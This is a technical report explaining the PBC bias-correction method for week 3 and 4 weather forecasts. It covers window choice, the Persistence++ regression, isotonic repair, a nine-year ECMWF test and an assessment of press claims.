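Like ABC's Dynamical++, Debias++ can average forecasts from several issue dates, although this includes older forecasts that started further from the target week. ABC could average as many as 42 issue dates. Guan and colleagues set the number to one in every configuration they used, so in practice PBC corrects only the latest forecast.

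### How long the window should be

Luck has a large effect on the average error when the window is short, because it contains few weeks, but a longer window includes weeks from a different part of the season, when the model's error may differ.

The cost of noise follows the same rule as for an ensemble of *m* random members, which loses 1/*m* of skill. The correction carries the noise in the average outcome into the new forecast, so estimating the error from *n* independent weeks costs about 1/*n* of skill at every threshold. (This leaves out the variation of the forecasts themselves, which usually changes the result only slightly.)

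Hindcasts that start two or three days apart cover overlapping weeks, so it makes more sense to count the separate weeks in each window:

| Days on either side | Separate weeks in 20 years | Skill lost to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100 | 0.010 |
| 28 | 180 | 0.006 |
| 35 | 220 | 0.005 |

In the rain cell, the four squared errors add up to 0.0137 and climatology's expected RPS is 0.80, so removing the bias raises skill by about 0.017. That is more than the skill lost to noise with any of the three windows. But if the errors were half as large, the gain would be a quarter of that, or 0.004. This would roughly equal the loss from noise with the longest window, while the shortest window would make the forecast worse. Debias++ always applies a correction, so it can slightly harm a forecast that had little bias.

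Seasonal change usually favors shorter windows. If the model's error grows steadily from May to July, the smaller errors before the target date offset the larger ones after it, so a long window does no harm. A long window does worse when seasons are short and distinct. Suppose a model's error at one threshold is −0.15 during a 29-day rainy season and −0.03 in the weeks around it. For a date in the middle of the rains, the average error is −0.15 over the 14-day window but −0.08 over the 35-day window, which leaves nearly half the error uncorrected. At a threshold with a frequency of 40%, the remaining error lowers skill by 0.02, about four times what the longer window gains by reducing noise.

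Forecasters who correct shorter-range forecasts face the same choice but often train on the most recent days instead of the same season in earlier years. *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (2015) tried training periods of 15 to 50 days and found that 25 worked best for its main method. *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018) found that the best length grows with the lead time, and settled on 40 days for forecasts one day ahead and 200 days for forecasts ten days ahead. Recent days are poorly suited to correcting week 3 forecasts because the last finished week began 25 days before the target week, so the training data would lag the season by almost a month or more. Because of this gap, the 14-day window of Debias++ never includes a week from the current year.

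For rain, a large sample may matter more than matching the season. Many days are dry and heavy rain is rare, so a short record contains little information about the upper thresholds. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that training on data from the same season did not make up for the smaller sample, and that the latest 720 days were close to the best choice for two standard methods. With 20 years of hindcasts, Debias++ can match the season and still have a fairly large sample, but the finding supports including the 28- and 35-day windows. PBC also drops ABC's option of a window containing only the target's calendar date.

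Debias++ calculates each cell's error separately, although pooling neighboring cells could reduce the noise further. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) notes that local corrections generally do better than regional ones if the training period is long enough, and that regional ones are usually unsuitable for the whole globe. A cell on a mountain range and the one beside it on a plain may well have opposite rain biases.

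ABC chose the window length by average error over the whole map, so all cells shared one window on any given date. PBC's criterion is also an average, the mean RPS. With only three candidates and about 300 past forecasts to compare them on, the choice is unlikely to be due to chance. However, one length cannot suit both a monsoon region and a cell where the error barely changes all year.

### What subtracting an average can change

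Debias++ corrects each threshold by its own average error, so it can change the shape of a forecast as well as shift it toward wet or dry. Suppose a model predicts too few extremely wet or dry weeks, and its past probabilities average 0.12, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.88 where the observed frequencies are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. The corrections are then +0.08, +0.03, −0.03 and −0.08. Each outer bin gains 8 percentage points, the middle three lose 16 in total, and the balance between wet and dry stays the same.

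But Debias++ makes the same change every week, whatever the model forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of staying below some threshold in half the weeks and a 70% chance in the other half, and the true chances are 35% and 45%. The forecasts and the outcomes both average 40%, so the average error is zero and Debias++ changes nothing, even though the forecasts are so overconfident that their skill is −0.25. Replacing them with the true chances would raise the skill to 0.01.

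Subtracting a constant removes the bias in the first section's error split but doesn't change the forecast's variance or its covariance with the outcome. Only Persistence++ can change how much the forecast varies.

Debias++ leaves the variance unchanged only for a single cell and time of year, because its correction changes as the window moves with the calendar. If a model's probabilities are 0.06 too high all summer and 0.06 too low all winter, its annual bias is zero, so a single annual correction would do nothing. Debias++ removes both errors, which lowers the squared error by 0.0036. In a split calculated over the full year, that gain would appear as lower forecast variance, because the forecasts would no longer have a false swing between summer and winter.

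### When the forecasting model changes

Subtracting the average past error helps only if the model still makes that error. ECMWF upgrades its model every year or two. The 2024 upgrade, for example, improved how the model treats the land surface and updated the land data (ECMWF, 2025). Either change could alter a temperature bias.

An outdated correction can easily make a forecast worse. If an upgrade cuts the error in the rain cell from −0.06 to −0.03, subtracting the old error leaves the forecast 0.03 too high instead of 0.03 too low, which is no improvement. If the upgrade removes more than half of the error, the forecast is better without the correction.

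Hindcasts from the new version solve much of this problem. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), a review of correction methods, calls them the ideal solution but notes that they take computing time that a center could use for a better model, such as one with a finer grid. ECMWF makes its hindcasts continuously alongside its forecasts, which IRI's *S2S data download summary 30Mar2021* (2021) calls "on the fly". Some other centers use a fixed set. For example, one of the corrections that Mouatadid and colleagues applied to the US model CFSv2 was a standard one based on hindcasts for 1999 to 2010.

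With the continuous approach, each new start date immediately provides 20 past years of forecasts from the upgraded model. In November 2024, ECMWF switched to running hindcasts every second day, which replaces the old data faster. The hindcasts now start on odd days of the month, and ECMWF notes that fixed dates allow direct comparison of hindcasts made in different years. For example, two model versions' hindcasts for 5 June cover the same past weather, so any difference between them comes from the model and its starting data.

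The new version can still take up to a year to cover every season. Guan and colleagues convert all available forecasts and hindcasts into training data, so for some months after an upgrade the average can mix the errors of two versions. According to the 2020 review, corrections that adapt in this way often get worse for a while after a model change. One remedy in the review is to include the model version as an input, which Debias++ does not do.

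Discarding the older data may not help. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) cites evidence that long training archives often give better results even when the model has since changed. Many upgrades change a given bias little, and an average over fewer weeks is noisier.

Guan and colleagues retrain PBC every day. For Debias++, this means adding any newly finished weeks and new hindcasts, moving the window along the calendar and recalculating the averages. For sea level pressure, about 29,000 global grid cells and four thresholds require some 116,000 average errors for each lead time, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly. On most days the correction barely changes, because each new week is averaged with a hundred or more others. After an upgrade, daily retraining lets the correction start adjusting as soon as the first new hindcasts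 arrive.

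## Persistence++ and the final forecast

Debias++ subtracts the average past error, so it shifts a probability by the same amount however confident the model is. Persistence++, the other half of PBC, can also adjust how much the corrected probability changes when the model's probability changes. It uses linear regression to blend the model's forecast with climatology and recent weather. PBC then removes any contradictions from each correction's output and averages the two outputs.

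Persistence++ is named after persistence, the forecast that the weather will stay as it is. Over the contiguous United States, ABC's version of Persistence++ had consistently smaller errors than plain persistence across seasons and years from 2011 to 2020. Mouatadid and colleagues take this as evidence for combining recent observations with climatology and a dynamical model.

### The regression

For each grid cell and threshold *k*, Persistence++ calculates

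corrected *F*(*k*) = β₀ + β₁ × climatology + β₂ × latest week's outcome + β₃ × earlier week's outcome + β₄ × model's *F*(*k*)

The two outcomes are coded 1 or 0, as in the RPS. Least squares finds the five weights, β₀ to β₄, that minimize the total squared error on past dates.

ABC's version had the same kinds of inputs but worked in millimeters or degrees. It also averaged the model's forecasts over the target period and all later lead times, while PBC uses only the forecast for the target week.

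For the week 3 forecast issued on 1 June 2020, the algorithm that Guan and colleagues give picks the weeks that begin 25 and 43 days before the target week. These are 25 to 31 May, the latest usable week, and 7 to 13 May. For week 4, the two weeks begin 32 and 57 days before the target week, which gives 25 to 31 May again and 30 April to 6 May. (The paper's prose has plus signs where the algorithm has minus signs, but with those the first week would begin after the issue date.)

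Each past week has its own thresholds, so a 1 for late May at the third threshold means that the week's rain was among the lowest 60% for late May. This coding discards some detail. If the threshold is 20 mm, weeks with 1 mm and 19 mm of rain both count as 1.

The climatology input is a frequency from the previous 20 years. At the third threshold it should stay near 0.60, but it can't be exactly 0.60 every week, because least squares could not then separate its weight from the constant β₀.

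In the rain example, suppose that the weights for the third threshold are 0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.40. Climatology is 0.56, the latest week was wet, the earlier one was dry, and 43% of the ensemble members have less than 20 mm. Persistence++ then gives

0.05 + 0.45 × 0.56 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.43 = 0.49

Meteorologists have long fitted observations to forecasts by least squares. *Spatial forecast postprocessing* (2022) describes model output statistics, a regression method from 1972, as one of the first corrections for systematic model errors. To predict whether more than 2.5 mm of rain will fall in a day, the same paper uses logistic regression, which replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve so that the result always lies between 0 and 1.

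Persistence++ keeps the straight line, although its outcomes are also yes or no. One advantage is that the squared error it minimizes is exactly its threshold's term in the RPS, so it trains directly on the score. The line can produce values below 0 or above 1, which Persistence++ resets to those limits. Using a line instead of a logistic curve makes little difference in the middle of the range, where most week 3 probabilities at the middle thresholds should lie. A line tangent to the logistic curve at 50% differs from it by only about one percentage point where the curve reaches 70%.

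### How the weights pull a weak forecast toward climatology

If the model's forecast were the only input, its weight would be *r*/*s*, the rescaling factor from the first section. A forecast uncorrelated with the weather would get zero weight, and the formula would always return the long-run frequency.

With the example's weights, the output changes by 4 percentage points for every 10-point change in the model's probability. If the model's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.80 and the other inputs stay the same, the output rises only from 0.40 to 0.64.

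This also helps when all 100 members forecast more than 40 mm, a case that Debias++ handled poorly. The model's chance of less than 20 mm is then zero, which Debias++ raises to just 7% and Persistence++ raises to 32%. Persistence++ corrects even a unanimous ensemble this much because, as the weight of 0.40 shows, large changes in the model's forecast came with much smaller changes in what happened in past years.

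Recent weather usually matters less than the model at this range. If a 0-or-1 input is as frequent as the outcome and is used alone, its weight equals its correlation with the outcome. Potential skill is the squared correlation, so a weight of 0.05 corresponds to a skill of 0.0025. A correlation of 0.30, perhaps for temperature in a cell beside an unusually warm sea, would give a skill of 0.09. The model's forecast may already include much of that skill, because the model starts from the current state of the ocean and land. Least squares fits all the weights together, so the weight on recent weather reflects only what the other inputs don't already provide.

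Estimating five weights also loses more skill than estimating one average. As a general rule, fitting *p* coefficients to *n* independent cases lowers skill by about *p*/*n*. With 20 years of training data, about 1,040 separate weeks, the loss for five weights is about 0.005, the same as for the longest Debias++ window. The sample is this large because Persistence++ fits one set of weights to all past dates, rather than only to those near the target's time of year.

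However, using the same weights all year leaves part of any seasonal bias in place. A least-squares fit with a constant matches the observed average over all its training data, but not necessarily over each season. In the rain example, the weights give the right long-run average of 0.60 only if the raw forecast averages about 0.595 over the year. Around the target date it averages 0.53. The model's seasonal error is therefore −0.065 relative to its yearly average, and a weight of 0.40 leaves −0.026 of it in the corrected forecast. Debias++ would remove the whole error, apart from noise in the estimate.

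### Which thresholds the input uses

For ECMWF forecasts of temperature and pressure, Persistence++ uses the share of ensemble members that fall below thresholds taken from the model's own hindcasts, as in ECMWF's routine correction. The regression therefore starts from the debiased ECMWF forecast, rather than the raw probabilities, and improves on it. Because the model thresholds vary through the year, they also remove most of the seasonal bias that the regression's year-round weights would miss.

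For precipitation, the input uses observed thresholds, so the calculation above uses the raw 0.43 rather than the routinely corrected 0.52. The input also uses observed thresholds for all variables when PBC corrects PoET, a neural network that adjusts the members of an ECMWF ensemble together. In these cases, the regression has to correct both bias and excessive swings.

### Putting the probabilities in order

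Persistence++ has separate weights for each threshold, so its forecasts for different thresholds can contradict each other. The same happened when Debias++ corrected the unanimous ensemble and gave probabilities of 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.06 for the four thresholds.

PBC replaces such a list with the closest non-decreasing list, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Statisticians call this isotonic regression, or projection onto the non-decreasing lists. *Conditional Outcome Equivalence* (2024) uses the standard algorithm for it, "pool adjacent violators", which replaces neighboring numbers that are out of order with their mean. Here 0.07 and 0.06 both become 0.065, so the repaired forecast is 0.04, 0.06, 0.065 and 0.065.

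One repair can lead to another. In the list 0.30, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.41, the second and third numbers are out of order, so both become their mean, 0.47. The fourth is lower than 0.47, so the algorithm pools all three, giving 0.30, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. The resulting list never decreases, and each group of pooled numbers takes the mean of its original values, as *Efficient, Anytime Algorithms for Calibration with Isotonic Regression under Strictly Convex Losses* (2021) proves for squared error. A mean of numbers between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1, so the repaired numbers are still valid probabilities.

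This repair can never worsen the RPS, whatever the outcome. To see why, let *x* be the original four numbers, *p* the repaired ones and *o* the outcome. The RPS of *x* is then |*x* − *o*|², the sum of the four squared differences.

The outcome is itself a valid list, because it consists of some zeros followed by some ones. Any blend of two non-decreasing lists is also non-decreasing. So if the forecast moves from *p* a small fraction ε of the way toward *o*, it remains valid. It can't be closer to *x* than *p* is, because *p* is the closest valid list:

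|*x* − *p*|² ≤ |*x* − *p* − ε(*o* − *p*)|²

Expanding the right side and canceling |*x* − *p*|² gives

2(*x* − *p*)·(*o* − *p*) ≤ ε|*o* − *p*|²

where the dot means multiplying the two lists threshold by threshold and adding up the results. This must hold however small ε is, so the product on the left cannot be positive. Now split the original error at *p*:

|*x* − *o*|² = |*x* − *p*|² + |*p* − *o*|² − 2(*x* − *p*)·(*o* − *p*)

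The last term, with its minus sign, is zero or positive. Therefore

|*p* − *o*|² ≤ |*x* − *o*|² − |*x* − *p*|²

Repairing the forecast lowers its RPS by at least the sum of the squared changes. *A projection approach for multiple monotone regression* (2019) shows more generally that, for the same geometric reason, projecting an estimate onto the increasing functions reduces its error if the true function is increasing.

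For the unanimous forecast, the guaranteed gain is only 2 × 0.005², or 0.00005, which is the gain if more than 34 mm falls. If 27 mm falls, the RPS improves by 0.010, because moving the last two numbers to 0.065 brings the first closer to its outcome of 0 and the second closer to its outcome of 1. Large gains would require forecasts whose numbers are badly out of order, which should rarely result from corrections estimated from two decades of data.

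When the repair gives two neighboring thresholds the same cumulative probability, the bin between them gets zero probability. Here, that bin is 20 to 34 mm of rain. Sorting the numbers instead would give 0.04, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, which leaves a 1% chance of 20 to 34 mm but empties the 12 to 20 mm bin. *Semiparametric Distribution Regression with Instruments and Monotonicity* (2022) compares isotonic regression with monotone rearrangement, which for four numbers amounts to sorting, and describes isotonic regression as simpler for repairing estimated distributions. With only four numbers, both are easy. The RPS can handle an empty bin, and the final averaging step will usually give that bin some probability.

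### Averaging the two corrections

PBC gives Debias++ and Persistence++ equal weight. The average needs no further repair, since a blend of two valid forecasts is valid. If *a* and *b* are the two forecasts, multiplying out the squares gives

RPS of the average = ½ × RPS of *a* + ½ × RPS of *b* − ¼ × |*a* − *b*|²

The last term subtracts a square, so the average of the two forecasts never scores worse than the mean of their scores, and it scores better whenever the forecasts differ.

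In the rain example, take the full output of Persistence++ as 0.17, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.75. The steps are then:

| | Under 5 mm | Under 12 mm | Under 20 mm | Under 34 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Debias++ | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Persistence++ | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Final PBC forecast | 0.155 | 0.33 | 0.495 | 0.745 |

If 27 mm falls, Debias++ has an RPS of 0.427 and Persistence++ has an RPS of 0.461. Averaging the two forecasts gives an RPS of 0.443, slightly better than the 0.444 mean of their scores. The gain is tiny because the two forecasts are nearly the same. They differ more when all the ensemble members agree. In that case, at the third threshold, Debias++ gives a probability of 0.065 and Persistence++ gives 0.32, so the average is 0.19.

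The average doesn't always beat the better of the two corrections, and here it doesn't, since Debias++ alone scored 0.427. Over many weeks, the average beats both if the gap between their mean scores is less than half the mean of |*a* − *b*|². Averaging therefore works best when the two corrections are about equally good but make different errors. Debias++ removes seasonal bias but doesn't shrink the model's swings, while Persistence++ does roughly the reverse, at least for precipitation.

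Averaging also affects how strongly the final forecast responds to changes in the model's probability. At the third threshold, Debias++ passes on all of a change and Persistence++ passes on 40%, so the final forecast passes on 70%. This may not be too much, even if 40% fitted past forecasts best, because much of the training data comes from hindcasts with 11 members, and chance variation in such small samples lowers the weight that fits best.

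To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose an unlimited ensemble would give probabilities that vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Chance would then account for 47% of the variance of 11-member forecasts and 9% of the variance of 101-member forecasts. If the best weight for the 11-member ensemble is 0.40, the best weight for the 101-member ensemble would be about 0.69.

Leaving bias aside, Persistence++ alone would then lose about a sixth of the skill available from the model's forecast because it shrinks the forecast's swings too much. Debias++ alone would lose about a fifth because it doesn't shrink them at all, and the average of the two would lose almost nothing. That is partly a coincidence of the invented numbers, but whenever one correction leaves the swings too large and the other makes them too small, their average will be closer to the right size than at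 least one of them.

### What the rain example shows about hedging

The final forecast gives the five bins chances of 15.5, 17.5, 16.5, 25 and 25.5%. It still favors a wet week, but the chance of more than 34 mm has fallen from 32% to 25.5%. Its scores for the five possible results are:

| Rain in the week | Raw ensemble | Final PBC forecast | Climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 5 mm | 1.815 | 1.483 | 1.20 |
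| 5 to 12 mm | 1.015 | 0.793 | 0.60 |
| 12 to 20 mm | 0.495 | 0.453 | 0.40 |
| 20 to 34 mm | 0.355 | 0.443 | 0.60 |
| over 34 mm | 0.715 | 0.933 | 1.20 |

In every row, PBC scores between the raw ensemble and climatology. If 27 mm falls, the correction worsens the score from 0.355 to 0.443. If 9 mm falls, it improves the score by more than twice as much, from 1.015 to 0.793. PBC reduces both the reward for a correct wet forecast and the penalty when the week turns out dry.

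Hedging improves the expected RPS only if it brings the forecast closer to the truth, because the expected penalty for wrong probabilities is the sum of their squared distances from the true ones. The raw and final forecasts are 0.020 apart by this measure. If the raw probabilities were exactly right, PBC's hedging would worsen the expected RPS from 0.735 to 0.755. If PBC's probabilities were right, the raw forecast would have an expected RPS of 0.812 instead of 0.792.

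In the second case, climatology's expected score would be 0.813. The raw forecast correctly leans toward a wet week, but its skill would be only 0.002, compared with 0.026 for PBC. Only the record of past forecasts can show which case is closer to the truth, and PBC takes its corrections from that record.

If PBC's probabilities were right, using those from ECMWF's routine correction instead would lower skill by only about 0.001 in this week. The gap is much wider for the unanimous ensemble, where PBC gives a 19% chance of less than 20 mm and the routine correction gives zero.

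### What each part contributes on ECMWF forecasts

Guan and colleagues scored the two corrections separately on ECMWF forecasts for 2016 to 2024. Each had a higher RPSS than the raw ensemble for temperature, precipitation and pressure in weeks 3 and 4. For temperature and pressure, beating the raw ensemble is a modest achievement for Persistence++, because its input already includes the routine correction.

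Debiased ECMWF is a harder baseline to beat, but Persistence++ alone beat it on five of the six targets, all except pressure in week 4. The precipitation result is the most informative because the regression starts from the uncorrected probabilities in that case and still does better than the routine correction.

When applied to new forecasts of week 4 pressure, Persistence++ had a larger squared error than the debiased ECMWF forecast. This can't happen on its own training data, because the regression could reproduce the debiased forecast by setting β₄ to 1 and the other weights to 0. Some of what the regression learned therefore did not carry over to new forecasts. Noise in the weights or the small size of the hindcast ensembles could explain this.

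Averaging Persistence++ with Debias++ made the gains over debiased ECMWF more robust. The projection step hardly changed the scores, as expected from the small guaranteed gain in the example. PBC still needs that step because users cannot act on a forecast with a negative probability for one of the bins.

These tests compare whole components, so they don't show how much of Persistence++'s gain comes from recent weather and how much from rescaling the model's forecast. If most of the gain comes from rescaling, larger hindcast ensembles would improve the method by giving better estimates of the weights. If recent weather contributes much of it, adding soil moisture or sea surface temperature to the regression might be more useful.

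## The test on nine years of ECMWF forecasts

The scores for Debias++ and Persistence++ come from a larger test, in which Guan and colleagues applied the full PBC method to ECMWF forecasts for 2016 to 2024. PBC had higher skill than both raw and debiased ECMWF for temperature, precipitation and pressure in both weeks 3 and 4. Its RPSS was roughly 0.02 to 0.07 higher than that of debiased ECMWF.

### Design

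The test has 939 target dates, each the first day of a week to forecast. They are all the Mondays and Fridays in the nine years except 29 February 2016. The dates fall on these weekdays because ECMWF issued subseasonal forecasts on Mondays and Thursdays until June 2023. Weeks 3 and 4 of a Monday forecast begin on a Friday, and those of a Thursday forecast begin on a Monday. A week that starts on Monday shares three days with the week that starts that Friday, so the 939 dates cover only about 470 separate weeks.

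PBC trained only on data available when each forecast went out, but this rule doesn't cover choices the developers made by hand, such as which thresholds Persistence++ uses for each variable. If they compared the options on these same nine years, the scores are slightly too favorable. The 2025 competition avoids this problem because it took place in real time.

Nine years is a long test for this forecast range, and it covers several versions of ECMWF's model. For most of that period, the ensemble had 51 members instead of today's 101, which probably makes PBC look a little more useful than it would be now. When a forecast has no signal, chance variation among 51 members lowers skill by about 0.02. A correction that shrinks the forecast's swings to 70% of their original size halves that loss, which raises skill by 0.01. With 101 members, the gain would be only 0.005.

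Guan and colleagues used a block bootstrap to check whether a gain could be luck. The method joins runs of consecutive target dates, each starting at a random date, into a new series of 939 dates, in which some dates repeat and others are missing. It then calculates the difference in skill between the two forecasts on this series. The spread of the differences over 5,000 repetitions shows how much the result depends on which weeks were in the test. The team calls a gain significant if a result this favorable would occur less than 5% of the time without a real improvement.

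The method draws runs of dates because neighboring dates are not independent. Their forecast weeks overlap, and a warm ocean or a disturbed stratosphere can affect the weather for months. Drawing dates one at a time would treat all 939 as independent and make the results look more certain than they are.

### Results

The table shows global RPSS for weeks 3 and 4. Guan and colleagues give PBC's gains as percentages, so the last column is calculated from them. For temperature and pressure, the calculation assumes the larger percentage gain belongs to the week with the lower baseline.

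| | Raw ECMWF | Debiased ECMWF | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.023 | near 0 | about 0.07 |
| Temperature | below 0 | 0.07 to 0.10 | about 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Sea level pressure | below 0 | 0.06 to 0.11 | about 0.08 to 0.13 |

For precipitation, PBC tripled the skill of the raw ensemble. For temperature and pressure, the raw forecasts were worse than climatology, but both PBC and ECMWF's routine debiasing made them better than climatology. PBC's lead over the debiased forecasts is therefore more informative for these two variables. It was 26 to 37% for temperature and 16 to 32% for pressure.

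Both the forecasts' skill and the gains from correction are modest. A simpler question with even odds shows their size, such as whether a week will be warmer or colder than the median for the time of year. If a forecast's probabilities are right and it favors one side equally strongly every week, a skill of 0.10 means it picks the correct side 66% of the time, and a skill of 0.13 means 68%. For precipitation, the raw ensemble's 0.023 corresponds to 58% and PBC's 0.07 to 63%. An energy company that makes hundreds of such decisions could profit from a few extra percentage points, but someone planning a single event would hardly notice them.

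PBC also reduced the bias, or average error, of the forecast probabilities across the globe. For temperature and precipitation, it removed more of this bias than the routine correction did. For pressure, Guan and colleagues report a substantial reduction compared with ECMWF, but they don't say that PBC removed more bias than the routine correction. PBC's percentage gains over debiased ECMWF were also smallest for pressure.

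The team also compared corrected ECMWF forecasts with FuXi-S2S, an AI model whose developers had reported that it outperformed ECMWF's ensemble at this range. Over 2017 to 2021, the corrected forecasts had higher skill for every variable in both weeks, and in at least 96% of grid cells. The two models rarely issued forecasts on the same day, so the comparison uses slightly different sets of dates, 522 for PBC and 514 for FuXi-S2S. This mismatch is unlikely to matter, because the corrected forecasts did better in nearly every cell.

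### What "98% of precipitation targets" means

The paper's abstract reports that PBC improves on debiased ECMWF for 91% of pressure, 92% of temperature and 98% of precipitation "targets", meaning grid cells. For each cell, Guan and colleagues pooled all the test dates, calculated one RPSS for PBC and one for debiased ECMWF, and counted the cell if PBC's was higher. The abstract gives each variable's figure for the better of the two weeks. The lower figures are 89% for pressure and 91% for temperature, while precipitation is 98% in both weeks.

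A cell counts as improved however small its gain, so a rise in skill from 0.050 to 0.051 adds as much to the percentage as a rise from 0.05 to 0.15. A small cell near the pole also counts as much as a large one at the equator. For pressure, which the test covers worldwide, half the cells lie more than 45 degrees from the equator but cover only 29% of the Earth's surface.

The percentages count cells where PBC has the better average score, and a cell can count as improved even if PBC gave the worse forecast in about half of its weeks. In the rain example, the final PBC forecast scores worse than the raw ensemble whenever more than 20 mm falls. If PBC's probabilities are exactly right, this happens in 50.5% of such weeks, but PBC still has the better average score.

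The percentages show that the global gain doesn't come from a few regions with very large improvements. If PBC had no real advantage, it would come out ahead in roughly half the cells by luck. That share could be well above or below half, because neighboring cells have similar weather and their results tend to go the same way, but 98% would be very hard to explain by luck.

PBC had higher skill than raw and debiased ECMWF in all four seasons, each with about 235 target dates. Checking each season is useful because a correction could raise the annual score by fixing a large winter error while making summer forecasts worse. PBC also improved on both baselines across world regions, although some of the regional gains were significant against only one baseline. Results for smaller areas are noisier because a single weather pattern can cover a whole region, leaving few independent cases.

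### How much skill warming alone could provide

A temperature forecast can gain some skill over climatology just by reflecting the warming trend, because climatology's thresholds are on average about ten years out of date. The following estimate of this effect is this report's own and uses invented numbers.

Suppose that warming has changed the true cumulative frequencies for temperature in some cell from 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 to 0.12, 0.28, 0.47 and 0.70. The warmest fifth of outcomes now occurs in 30% of weeks and the coldest fifth in 12%. A forecast that gives these four numbers every week has an expected RPS of

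0.12 × 0.88 + 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.47 × 0.53 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.766

Climatology has the same unavoidable error plus the squared gaps between its numbers and the true ones:

0.766 + 0.08² + 0.12² + 0.13² + 0.10² = 0.814

The constant forecast therefore has a skill of about 0.06 (1 − 0.766/0.814), which is most of debiased ECMWF's lower temperature score of 0.07.

The example assumes a shift of about a third of the standard deviation of weekly temperature, and how realistic that is depends on the place. If land warms by 0.35 °C per decade, the average week is 0.37 °C warmer than the thresholds imply. This is a third of a standard deviation where the standard deviation is 1.1 °C, as it might be in parts of the tropics. In a continental winter, where it might be 3 °C or more, the same warming gives a skill of less than 0.01, because the effect grows with the square of the shift. The global contribution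 must lie between these two cases, so warming could plausibly account for a noticeable part of the temperature skill of both debiased ECMWF and PBC.

Leaning toward warmth is less likely to explain PBC's lead over debiased ECMWF. New forecasts start from today's warmer ocean, land and air, so more of their members exceed the model thresholds taken from past years. Debiased ECMWF therefore leans toward warmth too, and most of the advantage from doing so cancels when the two are compared.

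PBC could still gain something if the model shows too little warming. PBC's training data include observations from past weeks, measured against thresholds that were already out of date, so it can learn how often the warm bins occur. The routine correction uses no observations and can't learn this. In the example, if debiased ECMWF missed a quarter of the shift, correcting this would add only 0.004 to the skill. If it missed half, the gain would be 0.015, more than half of PBC's lead for temperature. A direct test would score every forecast against a climatology adjusted for the warming trend.

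This objection applies less to precipitation, because rainfall varies so much from week to week that a decade of climate change usually has only a slight effect on how often different amounts fall. A strong trend that the model reproduced should also have helped the routinely corrected forecasts, but they had almost no skill for precipitation.

### Why the routine correction lowered the rain skill

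For precipitation, ECMWF's correction unexpectedly reduced the skill from 0.023 to nearly zero. A likely reason is that the observed thresholds are imprecise and the routine correction doesn't account for this, though this is again this report's own inference.

The four thresholds in each cell come from 100 past values, five from each of 20 years. The five weeks in each year start within eight days of one another and largely overlap, so the 100 values contain about as much information as 36 independent weeks. A threshold meant to have 20% of weeks below it may therefore easily have 13% or 27% below it in the long run.

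Climatology always forecasts 20%. The raw ensemble does better because it counts members against the actual threshold in millimeters. If that threshold is too low, fewer members fall below it and the forecast probability drops, as it should. A forecast based on the exact long-run distribution of rain would gain about 1/36, or 0.03, in skill over climatology without predicting anything about the week. The routine correction loses this advantage when it replaces the observed thresholds with the model's own, and its loss of skill was close to 0.03.

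For precipitation, both parts of PBC use the observed thresholds, so part of PBC's skill of 0.07 may have the same source. At most about 0.03 could come from it, so more than half of the skill must have another explanation. Better long-run odds for a given amount of rain are useful to a farmer, but they come from knowing the local climate rather than from predicting the weather three weeks ahead. The effect can't explain all of PBC's lead for temperature, because the forecast that Persistence++ takes as input there uses the model's thresholds, and Persistence++ alone still beat debiased ECMWF in both weeks.

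A second effect occurs in very dry places, where the lowest threshold is zero if more than a fifth of weeks have no rain. The scoring formula counts only totals strictly below a threshold, and no total is below zero, so the correct probability is always 0. The raw ensemble gives 0 automatically, while climatology gives 0.20 and is penalized every week. Getting the zero thresholds right is alone enough to give a skill of 0.06 in a cell with one and 0.33 in a cell with two. The test leaves out a cell only if its fourth threshold is also zero.

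PBC keeps this advantage, but debiased ECMWF loses it if the model produces drizzle in weeks that were really dry, because its lowest model threshold is then above zero. Outside deserts and dry seasons, a cell more than 100 km wide rarely goes a whole week without any rain, so the effect on the global score may be small. But if two of the four thresholds were zero in 4% of the cases scored, this would add 0.01 to the global skill, nearly half of the raw ensemble's score.

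### Claims in the press and outside reactions

Guan and colleagues found that PBC doubled the average skill of AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's AI model, from 0.03 to about 0.06, which reduced its error from 97% of climatology's to about 94%. Winn writes that PBC "doubled forecasting accuracy" when applied to a gold-standard model, but Guan and colleagues use "gold standard" for ECMWF's dynamical model. Lapointe (2026), in *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*, names the right model but also describes the gain in skill as a doubling of accuracy.

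Percentage gains are unstable when the baseline is close to zero. A gain of 0.046 is 200% of a baseline of 0.023 but only 77% of a baseline of 0.06. An earlier workshop abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, reported that PBC improved the dynamical model by 70 to 80% for precipitation and by more than 200% for temperature and pressure, but it didn't give the baseline skills. In the later paper, the improvement over raw ECMWF is about 200% for precipitation, while a percentage is meaningless for temperature and pressure because the raw skill is negative.

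Winn also reports that forecasts now beat climatology between two and six weeks "for the first time", but in the team's own test, debiased ECMWF beat it for temperature and pressure, and raw ECMWF beat it for precipitation. Unlike either of these, PBC beat climatology for all three variables. It was not the first method to do so, because the neural network PoET had positive skill for all three in 2024 even without PBC's correction.

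Judah Cohen, the MIT climatologist on the team, told CBS Boston that forecasts for this range used to be "basically a coin flip", according to MIT News' *An accurate 6-week weather forecast?* (2026). That fairly describes debiased ECMWF's precipitation forecasts. Its temperature forecasts score better, at 0.10, which corresponds to picking the right side of the median about two times in three. Cohen also told Lapointe that the team can "take an unskillful model and make it skillful". This fits the results for raw ECMWF, although the routine correction can also make its temperature and pressure forecasts skillful.

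PBC can work even if chaos theory is right, because it corrects the model's recurring errors and leaves the chaotic part of the error in place. The boldest claim about PBC is the headline of Paul (2026), *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*. The article's subtitle calls PBC a challenge to 50 years of chaos theory.

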